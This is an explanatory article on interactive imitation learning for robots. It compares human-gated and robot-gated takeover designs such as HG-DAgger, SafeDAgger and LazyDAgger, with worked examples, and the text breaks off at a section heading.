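# Robot-gated and human-gated intervention in interactive imitation learning

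## Why a learner hands control to an expert, and who can decide when

Interactive imitation learning is a family of methods for training robots, and sometimes simulated vehicles, by example. The learner is a policy, a function that maps what the robot observes to an action, and it practises the task itself. From time to time an expert, usually a person with a remote control, takes over, and the learner trains on what the expert did. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods by who decides when the expert takes over. In a human-gated design, a person watches the robot and decides, while in a robot-gated design, the learner or a monitor attached to it decides when to call the person.

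A simulated task in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both designs. A robot arm has to pick up a ring, which starts each attempt in a random pose, and thread it over a fixed cylinder. The arm can make mistakes when it grasps the ring or lines it up with the cylinder. Suppose the ring comes down crooked and wedges against the cylinder's side. Under human gating, a supervisor who has been watching since the attempt began sees the ring catch. She takes over through the keyboard, lifts and levels the ring, and gives control back once she thinks the arm can finish. Under robot gating, she does other work until a program running alongside the learner estimates that the attempt will probably fail and calls her. She frees the ring in the same way, but the program determines when to return control to the learner. The learner gets much the same training data either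 way, but the designs differ in how much of the supervisor's time they take and in what happens if the person or the program overlooks the wedged ring.

### Behaviour cloning and covariate shift

The simplest way to train the arm is behaviour cloning, which needs no takeovers. A person performs the task repeatedly by remote control, the system records what the robot observed and what the person did at each step, and an ordinary supervised learning algorithm fits a policy to those pairs. Hoque and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of the ring task, 2,687 pairs in all, and gave the cloned policy extra pairs to roughly match the human input the interactive methods received. The cloned policy succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts.

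Supervised learning assumes that a model will meet the same kind of inputs in use as in training. A robot policy breaks that assumption because its own actions determine what it observes next. A small error leaves the ring at a slightly unfamiliar angle, which makes the policy's next action a little worse and the angle more unfamiliar still. The resulting mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states the learner reaches on its own is called covariate shift. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) describe this problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, where they trained a small drone to fly through a forest. Their pilots steered around trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learner flew less well, came closer to trees than any pilot had, and then needed hard turns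 that no recording contained.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the expected number of mistakes a learned policy makes. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, and the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step as long as it sees the kind of states the expert saw. If errors did not affect later states, the expected number of mistakes would be $T\epsilon$. But an error can leave the robot in unfamiliar states for the rest of the task, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step. Summing over every step where the first error might occur gives a total that grows with $T^2\epsilon$. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes rises from 0.1 to as many as 10. Most tasks do not reach the worst case, though some do show the quadratic growth.

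The problem may be worse for robots. The quadratic bound assumes that a learner can match the expert's choice exactly most of the time, which is reasonable for picking one of five buttons but much less so for a motor command that can take any value. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that with continuous actions, the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. Their main result applies to smooth policies that choose each action from the current state alone, with at most simple randomness.

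That restriction affects how strong the case for takeovers is, because the exponential growth can be prevented without any back-and-forth between learner and expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed that two common practices prevent it. One is action chunking, in which the policy carries out a short sequence of actions before observing again. This is enough when the system is stable without feedback. When it is not, adding random noise to the expert's movements during the demonstrations works, because the recordings then include small recoveries. On one simulated running body, noise alone did about as well as more elaborate methods that go back to the expert repeatedly.

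A learner does not always need an interactive expert to imitate well, but there is a practical reason to use one. Noise teaches recovery from small deviations around the expert's path, but a ring on the floor is a larger deviation. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) observe in *Reward-DAgger* that current policies, including vision-language-action models, are still brittle in deployment, where one missed grasp or dropped object can spoil an attempt that was going well. Vision-language-action models are large pretrained policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Someone has to show the learner what to do after such a failure, and the easiest way to find out which states need demonstrations is to let the learner run.

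### DAgger, and the trouble with labelling

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, for this, and most later methods take their names from it. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the system fits a policy to the demonstrations. The system then runs that policy and records the states it reaches. The expert labels each state with the action they would have taken there. The system adds these state-action pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle, keeping whichever policy does best on a validation test.

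The learner's extra cost over the expert grows with $uT\epsilon_N$, apart from a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on everything the system collected over $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert does everything afterwards. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, as when a robot arm lifts a crooked ring and tries again, $u$ is small and the quadratic growth disappears. If the expert can't, as when a drone has hit a tree, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for behaviour cloning.

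The proof takes the labels as given, but people are rather bad at supplying them. In the forest experiments, the policy flew the drone while a pilot moved a joystick that had no effect, and the system recorded the joystick commands as labels. Pilots often turned too hard because they could not see how the drone would have responded, and they turned late because they were reacting to the policy's flying. Ross and colleagues drew a line on the camera image to show roughly where the pilot's command would have led, and replayed the video at a third of its speed so that the pilot could keep up. They also let the pilot take control to prevent a crash, which meant the learner got no data from the states just before impact.

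*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) measured the problem in an experiment where ten students trained a robot to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student supplied data for two policies. The first learned from 60 demonstrations given with a game controller. The second learned from 20 of those demonstrations plus 40 runs of the robot, which the student labelled afterwards from half-speed video. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time, and those trained partly on labelled runs about 40 percent. Five of the students then tried to reproduce, through the labelling screen, the commands they had just given with the controller. Their labels correlated with the original commands at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation.

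Bad labels probably explain only part of the gap. The robot's failed runs ended in awkward positions that called for complicated manoeuvres, so the higher held-out error of policies trained on those runs may reflect harder data as much as worse teaching. The condition that performed best was also plain behaviour cloning, which does not address covariate shift. The study does support the narrower claim that people teach better when their controls actually affect the robot.

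A takeover keeps both that advantage and DAgger's. The learner acts on its own until it gets into trouble, so the data come from states it actually reaches, and the expert then has full control during the recovery. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued for this in autonomous driving with *HG-DAgger*, a method that lets a human driver take the wheel and decide when to give it back. They also objected that some versions of DAgger hand control to the expert at random for single time steps, which feels to a human driver like steering lag. Drivers adapt to the lag, and the learner then copies the adaptation.

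### The gate as a switch with two decisions

Once an expert can take control, something has to determine who holds it at each moment. That rule or judgement is the gate. The policy that actually moves the robot is then a mixture of two others:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s_t) = g_t\,\pi_E(a \mid s_t) + (1-g_t)\,\pi_L(a \mid o_t)$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings at time step $t$, and $a$ is an action. The expert's policy is $\pi_E$ and the learner's is $\pi_L$. The indicator $g_t$ is 1 when the expert acts and 0 when the learner acts, so one term is always zero. The learner's term uses the learner's observation $o_t$ instead of $s_t$ because, as Kelly and colleagues point out, a human expert often has information that the learner lacks. For example, the expert may hear the ring scrape, while the learner receives only joint angles and the ring's pose.

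The indicator also determines which data HG-DAgger trains on, since only steps where $g_t = 1$ are added to the training set. DAgger has the expert label every state regardless of who is in control, and it chooses $g_t$ at random, with the probability shifting toward the learner as training goes on. Current systems store the indicator with the recording. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a multi-robot version of HG-DAgger that marks each frame as the policy's or the operator's, and filters the frames around each switch to reduce the influence of operators' hesitation and abrupt movements.

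A gate makes two different decisions, which the formula does not distinguish. While the learner is acting, the gate decides whether to start a takeover, and while the expert is acting, it decides whether to end one, which is called the handback. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) makes explicit that these decisions use different information by writing them as separate functions. Before a takeover, an automatic gate has only the state and the learner's proposed action, so it must predict whether the expert would object. During a takeover, it also has the expert's action, so it can measure how far apart the two actions are.

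For a person, handing control back is harder than taking it. A wedged ring is easy to see, but handing back control means guessing what the robot will do next, as *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) notes. The paper's automatic gate sets a stricter standard for ending a takeover than for starting one, just as a thermostat might turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. With a single threshold, control could switch between learner and expert every few steps.

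| Design | Who starts a takeover | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger with random mixing | A coin toss at each step | The next coin toss |
| Human-gated | The supervisor, who is watching | The supervisor |
| Robot-gated | The learner or its monitor | Usually the learner or its monitor |
| Hybrid scheme | Either the supervisor or the learner | Depends on the scheme |

Designers can assign the two decisions separately. *AutoIntervene* (2026) automatically returns control to the policy once the robot's state and the policy's proposed action both look like the demonstrations again. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which trains robots by reinforcement learning, uses a second trained program to choose when to step in, what correction to make and when to step out, though a person can still take over for safety.

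Some systems don't fit a 0-or-1 indicator. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026), which uses robots with two arms and dexterous hands, offers both full takeover and a copilot mode, in which the policy stays in charge and the operator's movements adjust its commands. Because both parties act at once in copilot mode, it is harder to say whose action the learner later imitates.

### What each design asks of the person

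A human supervisor already understands the task, so no one has to program that knowledge. She knows what the ring is for and can often see a failure coming. But she has to watch every attempt, including the many that go well, and she can watch only so many robots. She also has to be quick, and Kelly and colleagues warn that their method does not suit settings where the expert cannot recognise danger and react in time.

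The expert's judgement is also less reliable than the word "expert" suggests. In a study reported in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised three simulated tasks, and they tended to step in when the robot's progress had stalled. Judged against fully trained reference behaviour, their corrective action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. People seem to notice problems more reliably than they fix them, at least when each step is judged separately.

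A robot-gated design frees the supervisor from watching constantly, but the robot can request help only for problems that its signal detects. Li and colleagues, for instance, use a pretrained model that estimates task progress from video, and their gate fires when the estimate drops sharply or stops rising. A ring slipping out of the gripper should cause a drop, and a wedged ring should cause a plateau. If the arm scratches the cylinder while the ring slides on smoothly, the estimate may well show neither.

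Cai and colleagues show a case of this kind in a driving simulator. The gate measured how much several copies of the policy disagreed about the next action, a common proxy for uncertainty. When the car ahead swerved right, the human expert saw the need to intervene, but the gate did not trigger a request for help. With a more proficient learner, the same gate triggered a request on a curve that the expert thought the learner could handle. Lowering the threshold would reduce missed interventions but increase unnecessary requests, and if requests are frequent enough, the supervisor is back to watching full time.

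Getting help also takes time. In LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause until the person arrives, which is reasonable for an arm holding a ring above a table. A car in traffic can't safely pause, so its gate has to request help well before it is needed.

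## Running a human-gated training loop

HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues built for autonomous driving, is the historical model for human-gated training, and robotics groups were still adapting it in 2026. The learner had to steer a car down a two-lane road, weaving between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. In tests on a real vehicle, these cars were simulated. The expert could see them and drove with a second steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver watched the road.

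1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the system clones a first policy from the recordings. Kelly and colleagues used 10,000 labelled steps. An untrained policy would waste the expert's time by steering into situations that a half-competent one never meets.
2. The learner drives, and the expert watches.
3. When the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, she takes over by turning the steering wheel.
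4. She brings the car back to a safe and stable state and presses a button to hand control back.
5. The system keeps only the takeover as training data, but it also logs how uncertain the learner was at the moment the expert took over.
6. After another 2,000 steps of expert driving, the system adds them to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything and returns to step 2.

Kelly and colleagues ran five such rounds. The last one fell short of 2,000 steps because the learner no longer needed enough correction to fill it. On the test vehicle, the final policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. These counts are weak evidence because they come from so little driving.

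The controls in steps 3 and 4 suit the urgency of each decision. The expert takes over by turning the wheel, which also starts the correction, so they lose no time finding a switch. Handing back control is less urgent and can wait for a deliberate press.

### Turning takeovers into an uncertainty threshold

The uncertainty log in step 5 is there to answer a question that earlier work had left open, namely how much uncertainty is too much. The learner in HG-DAgger is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same task. The networks tend to agree in situations that resemble the training data and to disagree elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues call the size of the disagreement "doubt" and compute it as

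$$d(o_t) = \lVert \operatorname{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2$$

where $o_t$ is the learner's observation and $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs. The diagonal of that matrix holds the variance of each output, here the steering angle and the speed. If those variances were 0.03 and 0.04, the doubt would be 0.05.

The threshold is the mean doubt over the last quarter of the logged takeovers. After 40 takeovers, for example, it is the mean over the last ten. Using a quarter is a compromise. Early entries come from weak policies that behave quite differently from the finished one, but an average over only two or three late entries would be noisy.

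To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started the simulated car in similar-looking states on either side of it. The finished policy had about 0.6 collisions and as many road departures per kilometre when it started below the threshold, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12 road departures when it started above. A slightly higher threshold would have marked dangerous parts of the road as safe, and a slightly lower one would have marked safe parts as dangerous.

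HG-DAgger uses the threshold to help judge the finished policy, not to decide who drives, though Kelly and colleagues suggested using it for automatic switching later. The expert's reaction time also affects the log. If she always reacts half a second late, every entry records the doubt half a second after she should have acted, and averaging the entries can't remove that delay.

### What the learner can infer when nobody intervenes

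Discarding the learner's own driving wastes information, because a supervisor who watches for a minute without touching the wheel presumably found that minute acceptable. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) built a training method on this idea in *Expert Intervention Learning*. They argue that HG-DAgger teaches only recovery. A learner could copy every recovery perfectly and still keep drifting towards the wall, because nothing in its training data marks the drift as a mistake.

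Their method sorts each recording by the timing of the takeover. Steps that the supervisor let pass count as good enough, the last few learner steps before a takeover count as bad, and the steps during the takeover are examples to imitate. The learner chooses from a fixed set of actions, and in each state $s$ it picks the action $a$ with the lowest cost $Q(s,a)$. Spencer and colleagues call $Q$ an action-value function, but it doesn't predict future reward as it would in reinforcement learning. It is a score that training shapes to satisfy three constraints:

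- $Q(s,a) \le B$ for a good-enough step.
- $Q(s,a) > B$ for a bad step.
- $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ for a takeover step, where $a$ is what the expert did and $a'$ is any other action.

The threshold $B$ only sets where the scale is centred, and Spencer and colleagues set it to zero. When $Q$ breaks a constraint, the penalty is the size of the violation. This is $\max(0, Q(s,a) - B)$ for a good-enough step and $\max(0, B - Q(s,a))$ for a bad step. For a takeover step, it is the sum of $\max(0, Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'))$ over the other actions $a'$.

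Suppose a model car drives down a corridor and can steer left, go straight or steer right. The supervisor takes over after step 3, and the method treats only that step, the learner's last, as bad.

| Step | In control | What the car does | Constraint, with $B = 0$ | Current costs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learner | Goes straight, mid-corridor | At most 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | Learner | Goes straight, left of centre | At most 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
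| 3 | Learner | Steers left, towards the wall | Above 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Expert | Steers right, away from the wall | Right costs least | Right 0.5, straight 0.1, left 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Expert | Goes straight again | Straight costs least | Straight −0.3, right 0.0, left 0.2 | 0 |

The penalties add up to 0.9 if all constraints are weighted equally. Training reduces this total by lowering the score of the action at step 2, raising the score of the action at step 3, and bringing the score of "right" below that of "straight" at step 4. HG-DAgger would have used only steps 4 and 5.

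Marking the learner's last steps before a takeover as bad compensates for late takeovers, since the trouble usually starts before the supervisor steps in. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps, or about three metres of driving, mainly because the car planned 15 steps ahead, so a bad state was usually in the plan well before the car reached it. The method can also mark the first part of the takeover as bad. The learner then still copies the expert's recovery, but it also learns to avoid the states where she had to correct the car sharply.

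Spencer and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. Their method needed 311 steps of expert driving before the car stopped colliding, against 223 for HG-DAgger, although it did reduce expert driving in simulation. But the car steered more smoothly with their method, scoring 0.0135 on a measure of jerkiness, against 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver. A learner that trains mostly on takeovers weaves because takeovers consist largely of sharp corrections.

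All of this assumes that the supervisor takes over as soon as the car leaves the acceptable region and does not intervene otherwise. Reviewers of the 2020 conference version by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues doubted this assumption. One pointed out that people are inconsistent, that their standard for acceptable driving shifts as the learner improves, and that the right number of bad steps may differ from person to person. Another noted that an expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right supplies contradictory constraints. The 2021 paper tested a milder form of inconsistency, using a trained program that scored similar-looking states inconsistently. Both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

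Expert Intervention Learning depends more than HG-DAgger on the supervisor noticing mistakes. If the supervisor misses one, HG-DAgger only loses a correction, whereas Expert Intervention Learning records the mistake as approved behavior. In experiments by Spencer and colleagues, a simulated expert that intervened too readily kept the learner from reaching the varied states it needed to learn from, while one that rarely intervened gave it almost nothing to copy.

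### Giving takeovers more weight

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, also keep the learner's own actions, but for a different reason and with a simpler method. They worked with a simulated robot arm on two tasks, putting a rod through a ring and loading a pod into a coffee machine. Both tasks contain what they call bottlenecks, short stretches that require a precise sequence of movements. For example, a pod that is slightly off hits the rim of the holder. Operators watched the arm through a web browser and took over by holding down a button on a smartphone, whose movements the arm then followed. They tended to step in when the arm struggled to enter a bottleneck and to hand back control once it was through. The takeovers therefore show where the task is hard and how to get past that part.

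Interventions are brief, but they matter most in training. If a recording has 900 robot steps and 100 intervention steps, only a tenth of the samples in ordinary training are intervention steps. Mandlekar and colleagues' method, Intervention Weighted Regression, samples equally from the two groups, so each intervention step in this example counts nine times as much as a robot step. In general, the weight is $|D_R|/|D_I|$, the number of robot steps divided by the number of intervention steps.

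The learner's own steps stay in the training data because a policy trained only on takeovers may behave quite differently from the one the operator corrected. It would then fail in states the corrections don't cover. Copying some of its earlier behaviour keeps it close to the states where it has corrections to learn from.

Mandlekar and colleagues gave each method the same amount of human-controlled data. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of the best saved version of each policy. Three operators collected the coffee data, and one collected the threading data.

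| Training method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First policy, before any corrections | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| All steps, equal weight | 74.7 | not tested |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3 | 87.5 |

On the threading task, takeovers were no better than ordinary demonstrations until training gave them more weight. Most of the benefit seems to come from the weighting. Mandlekar and colleagues' method reached 87.3 percent success when trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger, while HG-DAgger reached 81.3 percent when trained on the data collected with their method.

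The weighting compensates for people's corrections being short, but it doesn't address late ones. The learner steps it copies include those just before each takeover, which Spencer and colleagues mark as bad.

*DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a vision-language-action model, setting the share of takeover data to half when training a robot arm with a five-fingered hand. After three rounds, the robot pulled a tissue from its packet in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 16 without the weighting and 15 when the same number of ordinary demonstrations replaced the corrections. For picking up a soft toy, the counts were 13, 4 and 7. With only 20 trials each, the gap between 19 and 16 could easily be chance, but the gap between 13 and 4 is harder to attribute to chance. On the toy task, as in the threading task, unweighted corrections did no better than extra demonstrations.

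### Rewinding and blending at the takeover

Human gating is now a common way to adapt vision-language-action models to a particular task, but taking over is harder when the robot's hand has many joints. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) changed the takeover in two ways for a pair of robot arms whose hands have 20 joints each.

The first change addresses operators intervening too late. The system continuously stores the last five seconds of the robot's state. When the operator sees an attempt going wrong, she picks a point in those five seconds and the robot moves back to it, so her correction starts before the error has grown. Expert Intervention Learning can only mark the steps before a takeover as bad, whereas rewinding lets the operator show what the robot should have done there.

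But the rewind restores the robot's joints and leaves the object where it is. Zhu and colleagues could not use takeovers for turning a marker within one hand, because by the time anyone intervened, the marker had moved and the old finger positions no longer fitted it. In *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), if an attempt fails, the operator manually resets the robot's surroundings to the state in which it failed and demonstrates how to finish from there. This restores objects too, but it adds work for the operator, and the demonstration begins at the failure instead of a few seconds earlier.

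The second change prevents a jerk at the switch. Zhu and colleagues' operators wear gloves, and the position of each finger directly sets the position of the robot's finger. If the operator's hand is open while the robot is gripping a marker, a sudden switch makes the robot drop it. The recording would also begin with the operator adjusting her fingers to match the robot's, which has nothing to do with the task. So a display first shows both hand poses and helps her line them up. The system then blends from the robot's last command to hers over two seconds:

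$$q^{\text{cmd}} = (1-\alpha)\,q^{\text{hold}} + \alpha\,q^{\text{teleop}}, \qquad \alpha = \min(s/2,\ 1)$$

Here $q^{\text{hold}}$ is the last hand command before the takeover, $q^{\text{teleop}}$ is the operator's current command and $s$ is the time in seconds since the takeover began. If the last command for a finger joint was 40 degrees and the operator now commands 50, the robot receives 45 degrees after one second, but the training data record 50. The learner therefore imitates the operator's own command, which for the first two seconds is not exactly the command that moved the hand. Lining up the poses before the takeover should keep the difference small.

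Han and colleagues keep the arm from jumping at takeover without any blending. Their operator steers the arm with a handheld cube that a camera tracks. At takeover, the system stores the poses of the cube and the arm. From then on it applies only the cube's movement relative to its stored pose, so it doesn't matter where the operator was holding the cube.

In Zhu and colleagues' procedure, the operator finishes the attempt herself instead of handing control back to the learner. She never has to guess whether the learner can handle the rest, but each correction takes longer. On a task that involved passing a marker from one hand to the other, success rose from 10 percent to 65 percent after 50 corrections and to 70 percent after 50 more. On all four tasks that allowed takeovers, corrections led to higher success than the same number of additional demonstrations, but took roughly twice as much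 operator time, including watching and resets. Zhu and colleagues did not test the procedure without the rewind or the blending, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Choosing which frames to learn from

A smooth takeover can still contain hesitation, and handing control back to the learner creates another problem. The 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* handles both after recording, during its first training stage. Its policy predicts actions in chunks of typically 30, or about one second of movement. A chunk that starts shortly before a handback would contain a few human actions followed by the learner's own, so the learner would be trained to imitate itself. The system therefore uses a chunk only if a person controlled the robot throughout.

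The system also drops the first few possible starting points in every takeover to leave out the hesitation. Even before that, a three-second takeover in the middle of an attempt has 90 frames but only 61 starting points for a fully human chunk. A correction shorter than a second contributes no such chunks, which could be a real loss for tasks that need only a quick nudge.

The developers also filter the training batches. They noticed that 5 to 10 percent of samples had unusually high loss, meaning that the policy's prediction was far from what the human did, and they leave the worst of these out of each update. This may remove accidental inputs, but as they acknowledge, a high loss doesn't show that the person was wrong. The sample may equally be the correction the learner most needs. Han and colleagues saw the loss jump at the start of each round and gave the corrections more weight because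 they took the jump as a sign that the corrections contained something new.

If a supervisor hands back control too early and the learner fails again, she has to take over a second time, which leaves a disjointed recording. Han and colleagues keep only the part from the last takeover to the end of the task. This discards any earlier corrections in the attempt, including good ones.

Yang and colleagues instead keep all the data, including failed attempts. They train a second network to estimate how well each chunk of actions will turn out under the current policy, and give more weight to chunks that look better than the policy's usual behaviour. A clumsy correction can then count for less than a good action by the robot, whereas the other methods treat human corrections as reliable by default. This seems a sensible precaution, given how often human corrections in the *Q-OIL* study were no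 better than the robot's own action. Across four tasks with 60 trials each, this approach beat a version of DAgger that copied only successful attempts. However, it depends on accurate estimates from the second network, and it turns the procedure into reinforcement learning.

### Retraining, and deciding when to stop

Systems differ in how they train the policy on new corrections. After every 50 corrections, Zhu and colleagues retrain from the public pretrained model on all the data, drawing half of each batch from the newest corrections. Han and colleagues continue training the previous round's policy. The 96-robot system trains while the robots are still collecting data and sends them updated policies at regular intervals.

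A single round is sometimes enough. Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator collect all the takeover data in one large round. Success on the threading task was about the same as with several rounds, while success on the coffee machine task was about 7 percent lower. The coffee task has more bottlenecks, and if the first policy fails at one, the operator may seldom see what it would do at the next.

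*DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows the whole loop at a larger scale, with a household robot trained to fold clothes. A single vision-language-action model controls two arms that take a crumpled garment from a basket, spread it out and fold it. The corrections follow HG-DAgger's procedure, with an operator stepping in when the robot becomes unsafe or unstable, or is clearly doing badly. Demonstrations and corrections together came to 37 hours of folding data, with 21.9 hours for shirts, 8.4 for skirts, 3.7 for trousers and 3.0 for towels. Su and colleagues worked through the garments in that order and found that later ones needed less new data, which they attribute to skills carried over from the earlier ones.

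The finished model succeeded in 92.5 percent of trials, compared with 76.3 percent for an established model trained on mixed folding demonstrations. The two models also differed in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections. In a separate test that used the same shirt-folding data throughout, increasing pretraining from 500 to 5,000 hours raised the success rate from 55 to 100 percent, so pretraining may well explain a good part of the gap.

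Su and colleagues suggest using the operator's intervention rate to judge whether more corrections are worth collecting. The rate takes no extra work to measure, and Kelly and colleagues' short final round is an early example of the same signal. But the rate also falls when the operator gets tired or starts to trust the robot too much, so a separate test of the policy running alone is a safer way to decide when to stop.

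In the 96-robot system, human takeovers are the first stage of training. In the second, the robots learn from their own successful attempts, and people just reset the scene and record whether each attempt succeeded. This second stage raised the success rate on packing phones from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. The developers switched because corrections require operators who are ready to watch and take over, and it is hard to add operators as fast as robots.

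## Running a robot-gated training loop

Robot-gated designs differ in detail, but the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The system clones a first policy from demonstrations, as in HG-DAgger.
2. The designer chooses a warning signal, a number that the system can compute while the learner acts and that tends to rise before a failure.
3. The designer sets one threshold for asking and, if the learner is to resume the task afterwards, another for handback.
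4. The learner practises. When the signal crosses the asking threshold, the robot calls the expert, who takes over.
5. The system records what the expert does. It returns control to the learner once the signal passes the handback threshold, or the expert finishes the attempt.
6. The system retrains the learner on the old and new data, recomputes the thresholds and returns to step 4.

The thresholds need recomputing after retraining because the signal depends on the learner. The same state can get a very different score, so a threshold that used to select only the worst few states may now select none, or half of all states.

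Steps 2 and 3 are the hard ones. SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger each changed them to repair a fault in the method before.

### Predicting disagreement with the expert

*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger to reduce the number of expert labels DAgger needs. The learner steered a simulated racing car from camera images, and the expert was a hand-written program that could read the exact positions of the road and the other cars. Zhang and Cho trained a second network, the safety policy, alongside the learner. It predicts from the same image, without consulting the expert, whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount.

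Training the safety policy requires examples where both the expert's and the learner's actions are known. Zhang and Cho had the expert drive to collect a separate set of images, ran the learner on them, and labelled an image unsafe if the squared difference between the two steering angles exceeded 0.0025. This allowed a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. They chose the limit so that roughly 20 percent of the initial training images counted as unsafe.

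"Unsafe" here means that the learner would probably steer differently from the expert, not necessarily that the car is in danger. The two seemed related, though, because among the sample images Zhang and Cho inspected, those rated unsafe tended to show other cars or the start of a sharp curve.

During training, the safety policy chooses at each step whether the learner or the expert steers. The system keeps only the images rated unsafe, adds them to the data and retrains both networks. Zhang and Cho compared SafeDAgger with ordinary DAgger. DAgger gathered up to 390,000 labelled images per round and trained on a random selection of them, equal in number to the images SafeDAgger kept. SafeDAgger's learner improved faster, and after three rounds it drove the test tracks perfectly.

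The same prediction both starts and ends a takeover, so control can switch between the robot and the expert from one step to the next. This did no harm in the simulator, where the expert was a program that could steer for a thirtieth of a second at a time, but a person can't take over for such short periods.

### Making handback stricter than asking

In LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues traced much of this switching to how takeovers end. SafeDAgger ends a takeover as soon as the safety policy predicts agreement, and that prediction is sometimes wrong. LazyDAgger still starts a takeover on predicted disagreement, but ends it based on the actual difference between the expert's action and the one the learner proposes. The designer can also require this difference to fall well below the level that counts as unsafe before the takeover ends.

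The trace below uses invented numbers to show what the second threshold does. Suppose a gate reads a risk score before each step of the ring task. With one threshold, the expert acts whenever the score is above 0.50. With two, the expert takes over when the score rises above 0.50 and keeps control until it drops below 0.30.

| Step | Risk score (invented) | In control, one threshold | In control, two thresholds |
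|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Learner | Learner |
| 2 | 0.35 | Learner | Learner |
| 3 | 0.55 | Expert | Expert |
| 4 | 0.45 | Learner | Expert |
| 5 | 0.60 | Expert | Expert |
| 6 | 0.40 | Learner | Expert |
| 7 | 0.55 | Expert | Expert |
| 8 | 0.35 | Learner | Expert |
| 9 | 0.25 | Learner | Learner |
| 10 | 0.20 | Learner | Learner |

With one threshold, control changes hands six times, and the expert makes three takeovers of a single step each. With two thresholds, it changes hands twice, and the expert makes one takeover of six steps. The second version takes twice as much active control time, but it is still cheaper overall if each switch costs the supervisor more than three quarters of a step. Anyone who has to put down other work and walk over to a robot loses far more than that. (The trace keeps the scores fixed for simplicity. In reality they would diverge, because what the expert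 does at step 4 changes what the robot faces at step 5.)

Hoque and colleagues measured the same trade-off on three simulated walking and running robots. LazyDAgger switched control 79, 56 and 46 percent less often than SafeDAgger. On the first robot, it used less of the supervisor's time regardless of how long a switch took. On the other two, it used less only if a switch took longer than 4.3 and 7.6 steps, respectively.

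The stricter threshold probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Hoque and colleagues also tested both gates on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with no further training during the test and with LazyDAgger's two thresholds set to the same value. Over ten trials, SafeDAgger switched 53 times and completed the fold twice, while LazyDAgger switched 21 times and completed it eight times. Both gates used the same rule for starting a takeover, so the improvement seems to have come from measuring, rather than predicting, disagreement during the takeover.

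During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's movements in each takeover, which widens the range of states recorded, as noise does in ordinary demonstrations.

Measured disagreement, however, falls only if the learner already has some idea of how to act during the recovery. In a test for *AutoIntervene*, a two-armed robot tried to open a box after a five-centimetre shift had made its grasp miss. A gate adapted from LazyDAgger caught 40 percent of these failures and never handed control back, because the learner's proposed actions stayed far from the operator's throughout the recovery. RND-DAgger, which uses a single novelty threshold to switch in both directions, caught 80 percent, but after a handback the score could cross the threshold again and return control to the operator at once. AutoIntervene's own gate made every switch correctly. It uses a separate threshold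 for each direction and requires two consecutive readings before switching.

The winning gate's developers ran this comparison on one task, with ten disturbed trials per method, so it is weak evidence for ranking the methods. It does show that a handback rule can fail by keeping the person in control too long as well as by returning control to the robot too soon.

### Asking about unfamiliar states and unlikely success

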